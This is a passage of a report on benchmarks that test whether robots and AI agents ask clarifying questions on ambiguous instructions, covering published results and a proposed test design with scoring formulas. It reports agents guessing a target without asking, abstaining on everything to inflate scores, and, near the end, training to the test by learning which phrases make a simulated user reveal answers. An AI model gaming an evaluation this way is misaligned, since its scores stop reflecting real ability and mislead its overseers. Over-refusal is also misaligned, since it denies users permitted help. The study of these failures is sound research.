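| Small model, rewarded only for success | Camera images | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Small model, unable to ask | Camera images | 33.7% | 22.4% | 0 |
| Random choice, perfect execution | List of candidates | 37.3% | 23.7% | – |

The last two rows show that the test is valid. A program that picks one of the candidates at random and then delivers it flawlessly succeeds 37.3% of the time, about what one would expect with two or three candidates. Ramrakhya and colleagues also retrained their model without the option of asking. It did no better than the random program, so, unlike in some LIBERO suites, the layout didn't reveal the target. An agent that scores well above 37% in Ask-to-Act must be using the user's answers.

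GPT-4o with camera images scored below chance, even though it asked nearly twice as many questions as it needed. The comparison slightly favors the random program, which started with a complete list of the candidates, while GPT-4o had to find them.

### Rewards for useful questions

The small model, LLaVA-OneVision, has half a billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate about 40,000 successful runs in which a program explored the house and a language model wrote the questions. It learned to ask questions, but not many, and on the harder tasks it asked only 0.8 times the minimum number.

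Reinforcement learning worked much better, provided the agent was also rewarded for its questions. It earned 10 points for finishing the task, 2.5 for each intermediate step, such as picking up the right cup, and up to 1 point in total for useful questions. A question counted as useful if it helped narrow down the candidates, which another language model, Llama 3, had worked out beforehand from the simulator's records. For example, if four cups of different colours are on one table, asking about the colour is useful, but asking whether the cup is on the table isn't.

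The agent rewarded only for steps towards the goal asked the most questions, 3.8 times the minimum, but did no better than chance. So it had learned to fetch objects and ask questions, but not to ask the questions that would identify the target.

The agent rewarded only for success scored 0%. An agent that fetched any cup would be right about a third of the time, so this agent never learned to do the chore at all. It probably completed the long sequence of steps by accident too rarely to learn from the reward. The result therefore shows only that a reward at the end was too little to learn this task from, not that rewarding success teaches agents not to ask.

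The best agent also asked 2.6 questions for every one it needed, because its rewards barely discouraged surplus questions. It lost 0.05 points for each one, plus 0.01 for the time step, and earned 10 points for success. Another question was therefore worth asking if it raised the chance of success by as little as 0.6 percentage points. Most people would want a larger improvement in return for the time they spend answering. Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained versions that could ask up to four extra questions without penalty, and success rose with the number of questions.

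### Finding the alternatives first

GPT-4o reached 96.2% when given a few worked examples and a text listing every object and its location. Without the examples it reached 56.1%, so a good part of the difficulty was identifying what kind of behaviour the task called for. In 2025, a capable language model could evidently resolve these ambiguities when given both the examples and the object list.

When the same model, given the same kind of examples, had to explore the house to fill in the text, its success rate fell to 61.8%. Ramrakhya and colleagues conclude that planning and resolving ambiguity are much harder when the agent has to gather the information itself. One likely reason is that a robot that has found only one cup has no reason to ask which cup the user meant until it keeps looking and finds a second. The success rate doesn't show how many failures came from stopping the search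 too early and how many from asking badly.

### A test on a real arm

The robot arm that Lin and colleagues built pauses its movements to ask questions. It was tested on eleven tasks, with 20 trials each. It had to put one of three fruits on a plate, pour from one of three cups, stack two blocks in one of two orders, or drop one of three cubes through a slot. The instructions, such as "Put the fruit on the plate", did not specify which object or order was intended.

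| System | Instruction | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The asking robot | Ambiguous | 82.7% |
| π0 | Clear | 79.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B asks, π0 acts | Ambiguous | 78.2% |
| π0-FAST | Clear | 39.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Clear | 20.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B asks, programmed movements | Ambiguous | 8.6% |

The gap between the asking robot and π0 is 8 trials out of 220, which could easily be chance. It is more useful to compare the asking robot's results with unclear and clear instructions. Its success rate was nearly the same when Lin and colleagues gave it the clear instructions directly, so having to find out what the user wanted barely lowered its success rate.

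Success rates can be misleading even in a test that requires questions. The two systems that used Qwen2-VL-72B had the same model for dialogue, but one succeeded nine times as often because it had a better controller for the arm. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted how often the dialogue alone identified the right object. By that measure, their 2-billion-parameter planner matched the 72-billion-parameter model when that model was explicitly told to look for ambiguity and ask.

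The small planner was trained on very similar cases, as its 1,150 training dialogues came from the opening camera frames of the demonstrations for these same kinds of task. Every instruction in the main comparison was also ambiguous, so a robot that always asked a question would not have been penalised. Ask-to-Act has the same limitation. These two tests show that agents can learn to ask useful questions, but not that they can tell when a question is needed.

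### Telling clear tasks from ambiguous ones

*ALFWorld-Clarification*, a text-based household test from June 2026, mixes clear and ambiguous tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how its designers removed either the object or the destination from half of a set of clear tasks and gave the agent an action for requesting clarification. But removing words at random can produce instructions that don't clearly call for a question, such as "put a mug somewhere", which a reasonable listener could take as permission to put it anywhere.

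*AmbiK* has 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks that differ by a few words. In one pair, the robot is told to make coffee and pour it either "into a ceramic mug" or just "into a mug", in a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass one. Each kitchen is a written list of objects, about 23 on average. Language models drafted the tasks, and people selected and checked them.

The ambiguous tasks are of three types, and a good robot should ask about only one of them:

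- Preferences (42%): only the user can settle the matter, as with the mug. The robot should ask.
- Common sense (42.5%): the instruction omits something most people could fill in, such as using the toaster to toast bread.
- Safety (15.5%): the missing detail follows from avoiding harm, such as choosing a microwave-safe plate for heating chicken wings.

Many tasks of the last two types are clear by the entropy measure, since a competent listener would have little doubt. They are useful because their wording resembles that of the preference tasks.

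*AmbiK* compares several ways of deciding when to ask for help. KnowNo keeps every option whose confidence passes a cut-off and asks if more than one remains. LAP adjusts those confidences based on whether each action is feasible. LofreeCP estimates confidence from how often the model repeats an answer. Binary, the simplest method, has the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain". The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives the share of tasks on which some combinations of method and model asked for help.

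| Method and model | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A good method would score high in the second column and low in the others. None of these methods comes close, and GPT-4 with LofreeCP asked slightly less often about preferences than about clear tasks. The GPT models tended to assign nearly all their confidence to their first choice whether or not the task was ambiguous, so only one option passed the cut-off.

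On KnowNo's own test tasks, the same code with GPT-3.5 asked for help 85% of the time and roughly reproduced the published results, so the implementation did work. Those tasks take one step and involve three or four objects, whereas a plan in *AmbiK* averages more than seven steps. Because KnowNo asked about 85% of one set of tasks and 0% of the other, it must be responding to something other than whether the user has been clear.

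No one answers the robot's questions in this test, and no one has to read them. The robot gets credit for leaving several options open, so the results show when it would ask a question but not what it would ask.

### Results with newer models

Most of the models above were old by late 2026, and newer ones are much better. In May 2026, Yeke and colleagues tested six vision-language models as robot planners, including GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for robots. The planners saw a photograph and an instruction they should not simply carry out. On average, they withheld action 41.3% of the time when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, but 2.6% of the time when it fitted several objects. GPT 5.4's most common failure, with 964 cases, was picking one plausible target without asking. Models in the GPT 5.4 family withheld action less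 often when given more time to reason, perhaps because they used the time to construct a plausible plan.

A prompt that presented abstaining as a legitimate response raised GPT 5.4 Mini's overall abstention rate from 15.4% to 88.3% on a sample of the instructions. But the benchmark contains no instructions that the robot should carry out, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

*CATWAY* has the controls that this test lacks, and uses newer models. In mid-November 2026 it gave household instructions, partly from *AmbiK*, to Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. These are small, inexpensive models, not the strongest of their time. A model could execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and each error carried a penalty. The penalty was 5 for acting on an ambiguous instruction, 1 for asking about a clear one and 20 for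 carrying out an unsafe one.

With a plain prompt, the models' errors incurred an average penalty of 0.83 per instruction. The penalties and the mix of instructions imply that a robot that asked about everything would have averaged 1.02, so the models did only somewhat better than they would have by always asking. The worst of the six set-ups averaged 1.15, which is worse than always asking. Telling the models the penalties lowered the average to 0.57.

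On two new sets of instructions, for a factory robot and a mobile robot, the plain prompt had a penalty of only 0.31, compared with about 1 for asking every time. Small models from late 2026 can therefore distinguish these cases fairly well under some conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the new instructions, which may have made the ambiguities easier for other models to recognise. The household labels are also more debatable. In *CATWAY*, the author chose actions for 80 *AmbiK* items without seeing the labels, and 10 of the choices differed from the labels.

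Confidence was still a poor guide when it was based only on repeated answers. The models classified each calibration instruction ten times, and all ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the set-up, so the votes did little to separate easy cases from doubtful ones. In two of the six set-ups, a rule based only on these votes never executed a clear instruction, because even a unanimous "clear" fell just short of the confidence it required. Combining the votes with the model's ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk lowered the household cost to 0.28. But the robot then executed only 72% of the clear instructions, compared with 92% under the plain prompt, and asked more needless questions.

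*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of October 2026, in control of a robot in a simulated apartment and gave it requests that stated only a need, such as making breakfast before the resident leaves. The model scored near the maximum on existing benchmarks, but in the apartment it focused on the object it was handling, lost track of the rest of the home and neglected obligations that nobody had spelled out. The experiment didn't measure whether it asked about them.

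*PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) tested agents that operate a computer on requests from simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions that all the models asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about requirements the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

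### Getting a useful answer

Even a well-aimed question didn't always help in *PersonaCUABench*. On the information tasks, agents met the missing requirement in 10 of the 33 cases (30%) where they asked about it, compared with 61% when the original request included the same requirements. Some of the difference arose because agents tended to ask on harder tasks, and the simulated user also limited how much asking could help.

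The same problem affected *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, from October 2026. The dataset has 258 Persian instructions for photographs of real homes and offices, of which 23 are ambiguous and 13 can't be carried out. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, could ask up to three questions before writing its plan. Another model simulated the user, replying from a stored list of questions and answers, or with "don't know" if the list didn't cover the question.

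In one case, the photograph showed two keyboards and the agent reasonably asked which one the user meant. The simulated user couldn't answer, though a real user could have pointed to the right one. After three rounds, the agent chose one arbitrarily, and its plan scored close to zero because the reference plan used the other. Unanswered questions of this kind accounted for 5 of the 12 worst results the researchers examined.

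The experiment also could not show whether asking helped. The researchers compared their system with and without the asking step on 39 instructions, none of which was ambiguous. Only six of the 99 instructions in the final test set were ambiguous. The system that could ask beat the plain model on that set, but it could also consult similar examples, which accounted for most of the improvement in the earlier comparison.

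In *CLARA*, real people answered the questions. The paper appeared in November 2026 but describes work done in early 2025. A chatbot looked at a photograph of something like an untidy desk, asked the user how to arrange it, and produced a picture of the result. Six participants compared this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced a picture directly from the vague request. They rated how well the pictures matched their intention on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini alone scored 1.40, and Gemini with the instructions the chatbot had worked out with them scored 2.97. The same model drew the picture both times, so the gain came from the clarified instructions. Six people are too few for a precise estimate, and even the higher rating is just below the middle of the scale.

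## How to build and score a test of asking

A fuller test than Ask-to-Act would mix clear and ambiguous instructions in the same kitchens and penalize each question. It could reuse the scenes, robot and automatic checks of an ordinary benchmark.

### Building the test

Take a kitchen with a red, a blue and a white cup on the counter, any of which the person might want. A designer could build the test in six steps:

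1. **Draw the goal at random.** A program picks one of the cups, say the blue one, and hides the choice from the agent. It draws again for every run, so the agent can't learn which cup goes with which layout.
2. **Write two instructions.** The clear one is "Bring me the blue cup" and the ambiguous one is "Bring me the cup." The scene, the goal and the movements stay the same.
3. **Give the agent a way to ask.** The action for asking has to be available in clear episodes too.
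4. **Provide someone to answer.** A simulated user knows the goal and replies to questions.
5. **Set a price.** A success earns 1 point, each question costs 0.1, and the agent knows this in advance.
6. **Repeat the ambiguous episodes with the answers withheld.** The agent can still ask, but the user replies, "I can't talk right now."

With the random draw, a guess succeeds a third of the time, so guessing gets the credit it deserves. In AmbiBench, the phone test by Sun and colleagues, an agent that accepts the app's default always fails, by contrast.

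Programs can write the pairs, but people need to check them against the scene. *Beyond Single Models* (2025) describes a generator for a table of coloured blocks and bowls. To make an instruction ambiguous, it replaces "block" with a word like "item", "thing" or "cube". "Item" and "thing" could also mean a bowl, but "cube" couldn't, so that version is as clear as the original.

Pairs like "the blue cup" and "the cup" also have a weakness. The ambiguous instruction is always the one without a colour, so an agent could learn when to ask without looking at the cups. Wu and colleagues had this problem with their questions for robots, where a model trained without images did as well as one trained with them. The remedy is to use each sentence in two kitchens:

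| | Three cups, one plate | One cup, three plates |
|---|---|---|
| "Bring me the cup" | Ambiguous | Clear |
| "Bring me the plate" | Clear | Ambiguous |

Each instruction is now ambiguous half the time, and each kitchen comes with an ambiguous instruction half the time, so an agent that considers only the instruction or only the kitchen can't do better than chance at deciding when to ask.

The agent's general instructions mustn't give the answer away either. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) tested programming agents on 2,250 tasks they had deliberately made ambiguous, and told every agent to ask about anything unclear and not to guess. This is a reasonable way to study how well agents ask, but the clarification scores include no clear tasks, so they can't show whether the agents know when to ask.

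Withholding the answers shows whether the goal has leaked. If an agent still fetches the right cup much more than a third of the time, it must be getting the information from something other than the user, such as the order in which the simulator lists the cups. Ramrakhya and colleagues checked for this by retraining their agent without the ability to ask. Withholding answers takes less effort and works for agents the designer can't retrain.

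### Scores for three policies

Suppose three robots never drop anything, and that asking "Which cup?" once is enough to learn which cup is meant. The table gives their average scores, and the mean covers the first two columns.

| Policy | Clear | Ambiguous | Mean | Ambiguous, answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Always asks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
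| Asks only when the instruction is ambiguous | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

On clear instructions, the selective robot scores the same as the one that never asks, and on ambiguous instructions it scores the same as the one that always asks. All three robots have different mean scores across the two types of instruction.

When the user withholds the answer, the robots that ask lose 0.1 for asking and then have to guess, so they average 1/3 − 0.1, or about 0.23. A robot that asks at the right moments but ignores the replies would average 0.23 whether or not the user answers. Comparing scores with and without answers therefore shows whether a robot uses the replies.

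The mean scores depend on the share of instructions that are ambiguous, a. The robot that never asks averages 1 − 2a/3, the one that always asks averages 0.9, and the selective one averages 1 − 0.1a. The selective robot leads whenever the test contains both clear and ambiguous instructions, but the robot that never asks beats the one that always asks if fewer than 15% of the instructions are ambiguous. Benchmarks should therefore publish separate scores for clear and ambiguous instructions, so that readers can weight them to suit their own homes.

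The penalty for asking also matters, because without one the robot that always asks would tie with the selective one. At any penalty above 2/3, the decision rule favours guessing, so a sensible robot would stop asking. Running the test with penalties of 0.1 and 0.7 would show whether an agent takes the penalty into account, which the models that Pathak and Krishna tested did not do.

Real robots sometimes drop things. Episodes with clear instructions show how often, because they require the same movements as the ambiguous ones. If a robot succeeds in 70% of clear episodes and 68% of ambiguous ones, having to find out which cup the person wanted has hardly lowered its success rate.

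### Ask-to-Act's efficiency score

Ramrakhya and colleagues combine success and questions in a different way. Their efficiency score for an episode is

success / (1 + |relevant questions − K| + irrelevant questions)

where success is 1 or 0 and K is the minimum number of questions needed to identify the object. An agent that succeeds after asking exactly the right questions scores 1.

If K is 1 and the robot fetches the right cup by a lucky guess, without asking, it scores 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, half the maximum. A robot that asked the right question and one irrelevant one would get the same score, even though it had the information to choose the right cup.

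Each surplus question also lowers the score by less than the one before. The first lowers it from 1 to 0.5, but the tenth lowers it only from 0.10 to 0.09. A person probably loses more patience with each extra question than with the one before.

K is hard to define when the user can only say yes or no. With three cups of different colours, a sensible robot asks "Is it the red one?" and needs a second question only if the answer is no. If the designer sets K at 2, a robot that gets a "yes" first and stops asking scores 0.5, and if K is 1, a robot that gets a "no" first and has to ask again also scores 0.5.

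The efficiency score can favor an agent that few households would prefer. GPT-4o with a full text description of the house succeeded 56.1% of the time without worked examples and 96.2% with them, yet its efficiency score was slightly higher without them (50.5% against 49.7%).

The published efficiency score for the agent that couldn't ask doesn't seem to fit the formula. The agent scored 25.7%, with a success rate of 33.7%. If every task requires at least one question, an agent that asks none can score at most half its success rate, or about 16.9%. Perhaps some tasks needed no question, or the calculation differed from the published formula.

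Ramrakhya and colleagues also report the ratio of questions asked to K. On the harder tasks, GPT-4o with camera images had a nearly ideal ratio of 1.1 but succeeded only 19.8% of the time, so a good ratio doesn't guarantee that the agent asked the right questions. The ratio also can't measure over-asking on clear instructions, because K is 0 and the ratio is undefined.

The efficiency score works on clear instructions, where a success without questions earns 1 and a success after one needless question earns 0.5. Averaged over clear and ambiguous instructions, the three robots score 0.58, 0.75 and 1.00, which ranks them in the same order as before. So the choice of formula matters less than testing both kinds of instruction.

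### Who answers the questions?

The simplest simulated users answer only certain kinds of question. Ask-to-Act allows three forms of yes-or-no question, which makes the answers reliable but rules out "Which cup?", the question most people would ask and one that would identify the cup immediately. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, and three equally likely cups leave 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so the robot sometimes needs two questions.

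A fixed reply is simpler still. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate websites while watching video from the user's point of view. In the tasks that call for clarification, the agent's first question always gets the same prepared reply, so even an irrelevant question would get the missing information, such as which product the user wants. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this measures whether an agent seeks clarification, not how well it words the question.

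*ClarEval* uses a scripted user. Each coding task comes with a list of topics and replies, so if the agent asks how to order a list, the user might tell it to sort the list in descending order. On a sample of 200 exchanges, the script and a language model agreed 96.5% of the time about whether the agent had asked for the missing information. Most of the disagreements were good questions that the script missed, such as one about "data hygiene" when the script listed "null values". In such cases, the user falsely says it has no specific requirements and tells the agent to follow standard practice, which encourages an agent that asked a good question to guess. "I don't understand the question" would be a safer default.

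A language model playing the user can understand any wording, but it may say too much. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) had seven models play customers in 375 customer-service tasks, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer. In 24.4% of the successful episodes, the customer had broken its instructions. The most common fault overall was giving information before the agent asked for it, as when one customer opened the conversation with a name and phone number.

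Early disclosure made little difference to the agent's success rate in those tasks, but the agent asked fewer questions. It would be a bigger problem in a test of asking, because an ambiguous instruction becomes clear if the simulated user mentions that the blue cup is its favourite before the agent asks.

Designers can reduce such leaks with strict rules for the simulated user. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the user never volunteers a detail, reveals one only when a question matches it, and otherwise deflects with replies like "you decide for me". *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict user for training as well, because a model learns to ask generic questions if the user reveals the goal in response to any question.

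Test builders can also audit the simulated user's replies. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that its simulated user gave away the correct answer in 0.7% of replies. These leaks occurred in only 1.9% of the cases where asking corrected a wrong answer, so they hardly affected the results. An audit in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that the user gave only 1% to 3% of its details without being asked. But the user was supposed to give one detail at a time, and 31% of its answers to one assistant contained at least two.

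In the three-cup kitchen, the language model could translate the robot's question into a query, such as the colour of the target, and an ordinary program could look up the answer in the simulator. The model wouldn't need to be given the goal, so it couldn't leak it.

A simulated user that follows its instructions may still behave unlike a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the customer's role in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, which were more cooperative and gave more information at the start. People also wrote far more short messages (29% of their turns, against 1% for GPT-4o), and someone who answers a robot's question with "that one" is harder to help than a model that answers in full sentences.

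*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

A simulated user might also favour one agent, perhaps because the same model plays both roles. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that three existing sets of checks failed to detect a simulated user altered to give one agent more favourable feedback, even though the alteration changed the agents' ranking. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, then reporting whether the agents still rank in the same order.

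Some of the answers should be unhelpful or wrong, as people's sometimes are. Pathak and Krishna used answers that were right 80% of the time, useless 15% and wrong 5%. At those rates, a robot that guesses after a useless answer and believes a wrong one would score 0.75 for asking about the three cups instead of 0.90, still far above the 0.33 for guessing without asking.

### Scoring a question by the information it gains

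A robot can succeed after a poor question, or fail after a good one because it drops the cup. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, score each question directly. Their method, CIGAsk, trains a language model that answers questions about text and tables. It works as follows:

1. The model asks for clarification, and a simulated user replies.
2. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, calculates the probability of the correct final answer given the conversation so far.
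3. The frozen copy calculates the probability again with the user's reply removed.
4. The question's score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second.

In the three-cup kitchen, the right cup starts with a probability of 1/3. The reply "the blue one" raises this to 1, a gain of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. "Not the red one" raises it only to 1/2, a gain of 0.58 bits. An irrelevant reply scores zero, and a misleading one scores below zero.

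In one of CIGAsk's examples, a user asks for a figure from a financial table covering two years without saying which year they mean. If the model asks, "Could you provide more context?", the user only restates the request, and the model gives the wrong figure. If it asks, "Which period are you asking about?", the user supplies the year and the model answers correctly.

The score concerns only the final answer, so it would give no credit to the airline question in Huang and colleagues' example, where both flights are on the same airline. Deng and colleagues instead measure progress towards a description of the user's goal, so the same question could earn credit if that description mentioned an airline.

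Scoring a model's questions doesn't teach it when to ask them. CIGAsk separately rewards asking about ambiguous items and penalizes asking about clear ones. Without this reward and penalty, the model asked about 17.1% of the ambiguous items in its main test. The full version asked about 87.3% of the ambiguous items and 26.0% of the clear ones. About 16% of the items in that dataset are ambiguous, so at those rates roughly three in five of the full version's questions were unnecessary.

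CIGAsk works only with text, and its scores depend on the frozen model's probabilities. A robot test with a known list of cups could use a simple program instead of the model to count how many cups match the request before and after each reply. With either method, a user who volunteers extra information would make a poor question score well.

### Planting a misunderstanding

To compare how well robots recover from a mistake, the designer needs them all to make the same one. The simulated user can arrange this by misspeaking. Suppose there are three cups and a blue plate on the counter:

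1. The hidden goal is the blue cup, but the user says, "Bring me the red cup."
2. The robot lifts the red cup.
3. The user says, "Sorry, I meant the blue one."
4. The program checks whether the robot brings the blue cup.

In one type of episode, the user asks for a cup, and the instruction seems clear, so the robot has no reason to ask. The user then corrects the robot while it is moving, which is called a third-position repair. A blue plate in the scene tests whether the robot remembers that the user wanted a cup. In other episodes, the user should say "Yes, that one" during the movement, to identify robots that change course after any remark. The correction should always come at the same point in the movement, because late corrections are harder for robots to follow.

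In the written tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, a language model playing the user has to judge whether the agent's answer matches what the user meant. In a simulated kitchen, the program can compare the object in the gripper with the hidden goal.

Designers should score these episodes separately. Suppose the user also corrected wrong guesses in the ambiguous episodes, each correction lowered the score by 0.1, and the robot always recovered. A robot that never asked would then average 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.9), or 0.93, which is more than the 0.90 it would get by asking. That might be the right result for cups, which are easy to exchange, but the score would not show whether the robot could ask when it needed to.

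The recovery score should account for the number of corrections and any damage the agent does along the way. In *EgoUseBench*, an agent that fixes a mistake before the end loses no points. That is reasonable when the task is filling a shopping basket, but a robot that has poured away someone's tea shouldn't get full marks for fetching the right cup afterwards.

### Cost, artificial ambiguity and training to the test

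The test needs more preparation than an ordinary benchmark, but it doesn't need many episodes. When 3% of instructions were ambiguous, distinguishing an agent that never asks from one that asks when needed took about 2,400 episodes per agent, assuming both complete 90% of the tasks they interpret correctly. If half the instructions were ambiguous, the agent that never asks would succeed 60% of the time and the other 90%, so by the same calculation about 15 episodes per agent would be enough. Distinguishing two agents that both ask fairly well would take more.

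Running 100 scenes in four versions each would make 400 episodes, as many as Hugging Face recommends for LIBERO. The versions would have a clear instruction, an ambiguous one, an ambiguous one with no answers to the agent's questions, and a planted misunderstanding. The simulated user would add little to the cost. In Jain and Sandhu's comparison, an open model, Gemma-31B, followed all its instructions in about 85% of conversations, for less than two cents per conversation.

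Human checking would probably be the larger expense, and it is hard to avoid. Chen and colleagues ran their tasks through several automatic checks, but when two people then reviewed a sample of 40, both accepted only 90%.

A more serious objection is that the ambiguity is artificial. A designer deletes a word like "blue" from an instruction on purpose, while real speakers often don't notice what they have left out. Li, Wu and Chang had two experts rate how natural 50 of *ClarEval*'s tasks sounded compared with real questions from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. The average ratings were 4.12 and 4.25 out of 5, so the wording is mostly believable. But some tasks are extremely vague, such as "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them." GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the ambiguous tasks and 89.0% once it had the missing details, so guessing rarely worked. Ambiguity in household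 instructions may often be milder, with one reading more likely than the others.

Recordings of people instructing each other are a better source of wording. In the IGLU building game, 13% of the instructions were unclear to a second worker. A designer could rebuild those scenes, keep the original words and draw a new goal from the interpretations that remain possible. If 13% of the kitchen instructions were ambiguous, the three robots would average 0.91, 0.90 and 0.99, so the robot that never asks would score slightly higher than the one that always asks.

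Developers will also train on any test that becomes popular. A robot could learn to count the objects that match the instruction and ask whenever there is more than one. This would improve on most current VLAs and earn full marks in the three-cup kitchen. But it would also make the robot ask which of three identical glasses to bring, or which cup the person meant when they were pointing at one. The test should include such scenes among its clear episodes.

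The test should also hold back some kinds of ambiguity from training, as well as some kitchens. In Ask-to-Act, the small model rewarded for useful questions succeeded 89.8% of the time in new kitchens but only 65.2% when the tasks also required more questions than its training tasks had. An agent can also learn which phrases make a particular simulated user talk, so the organisers could release one simulated user for training and keep a different one for the final test.
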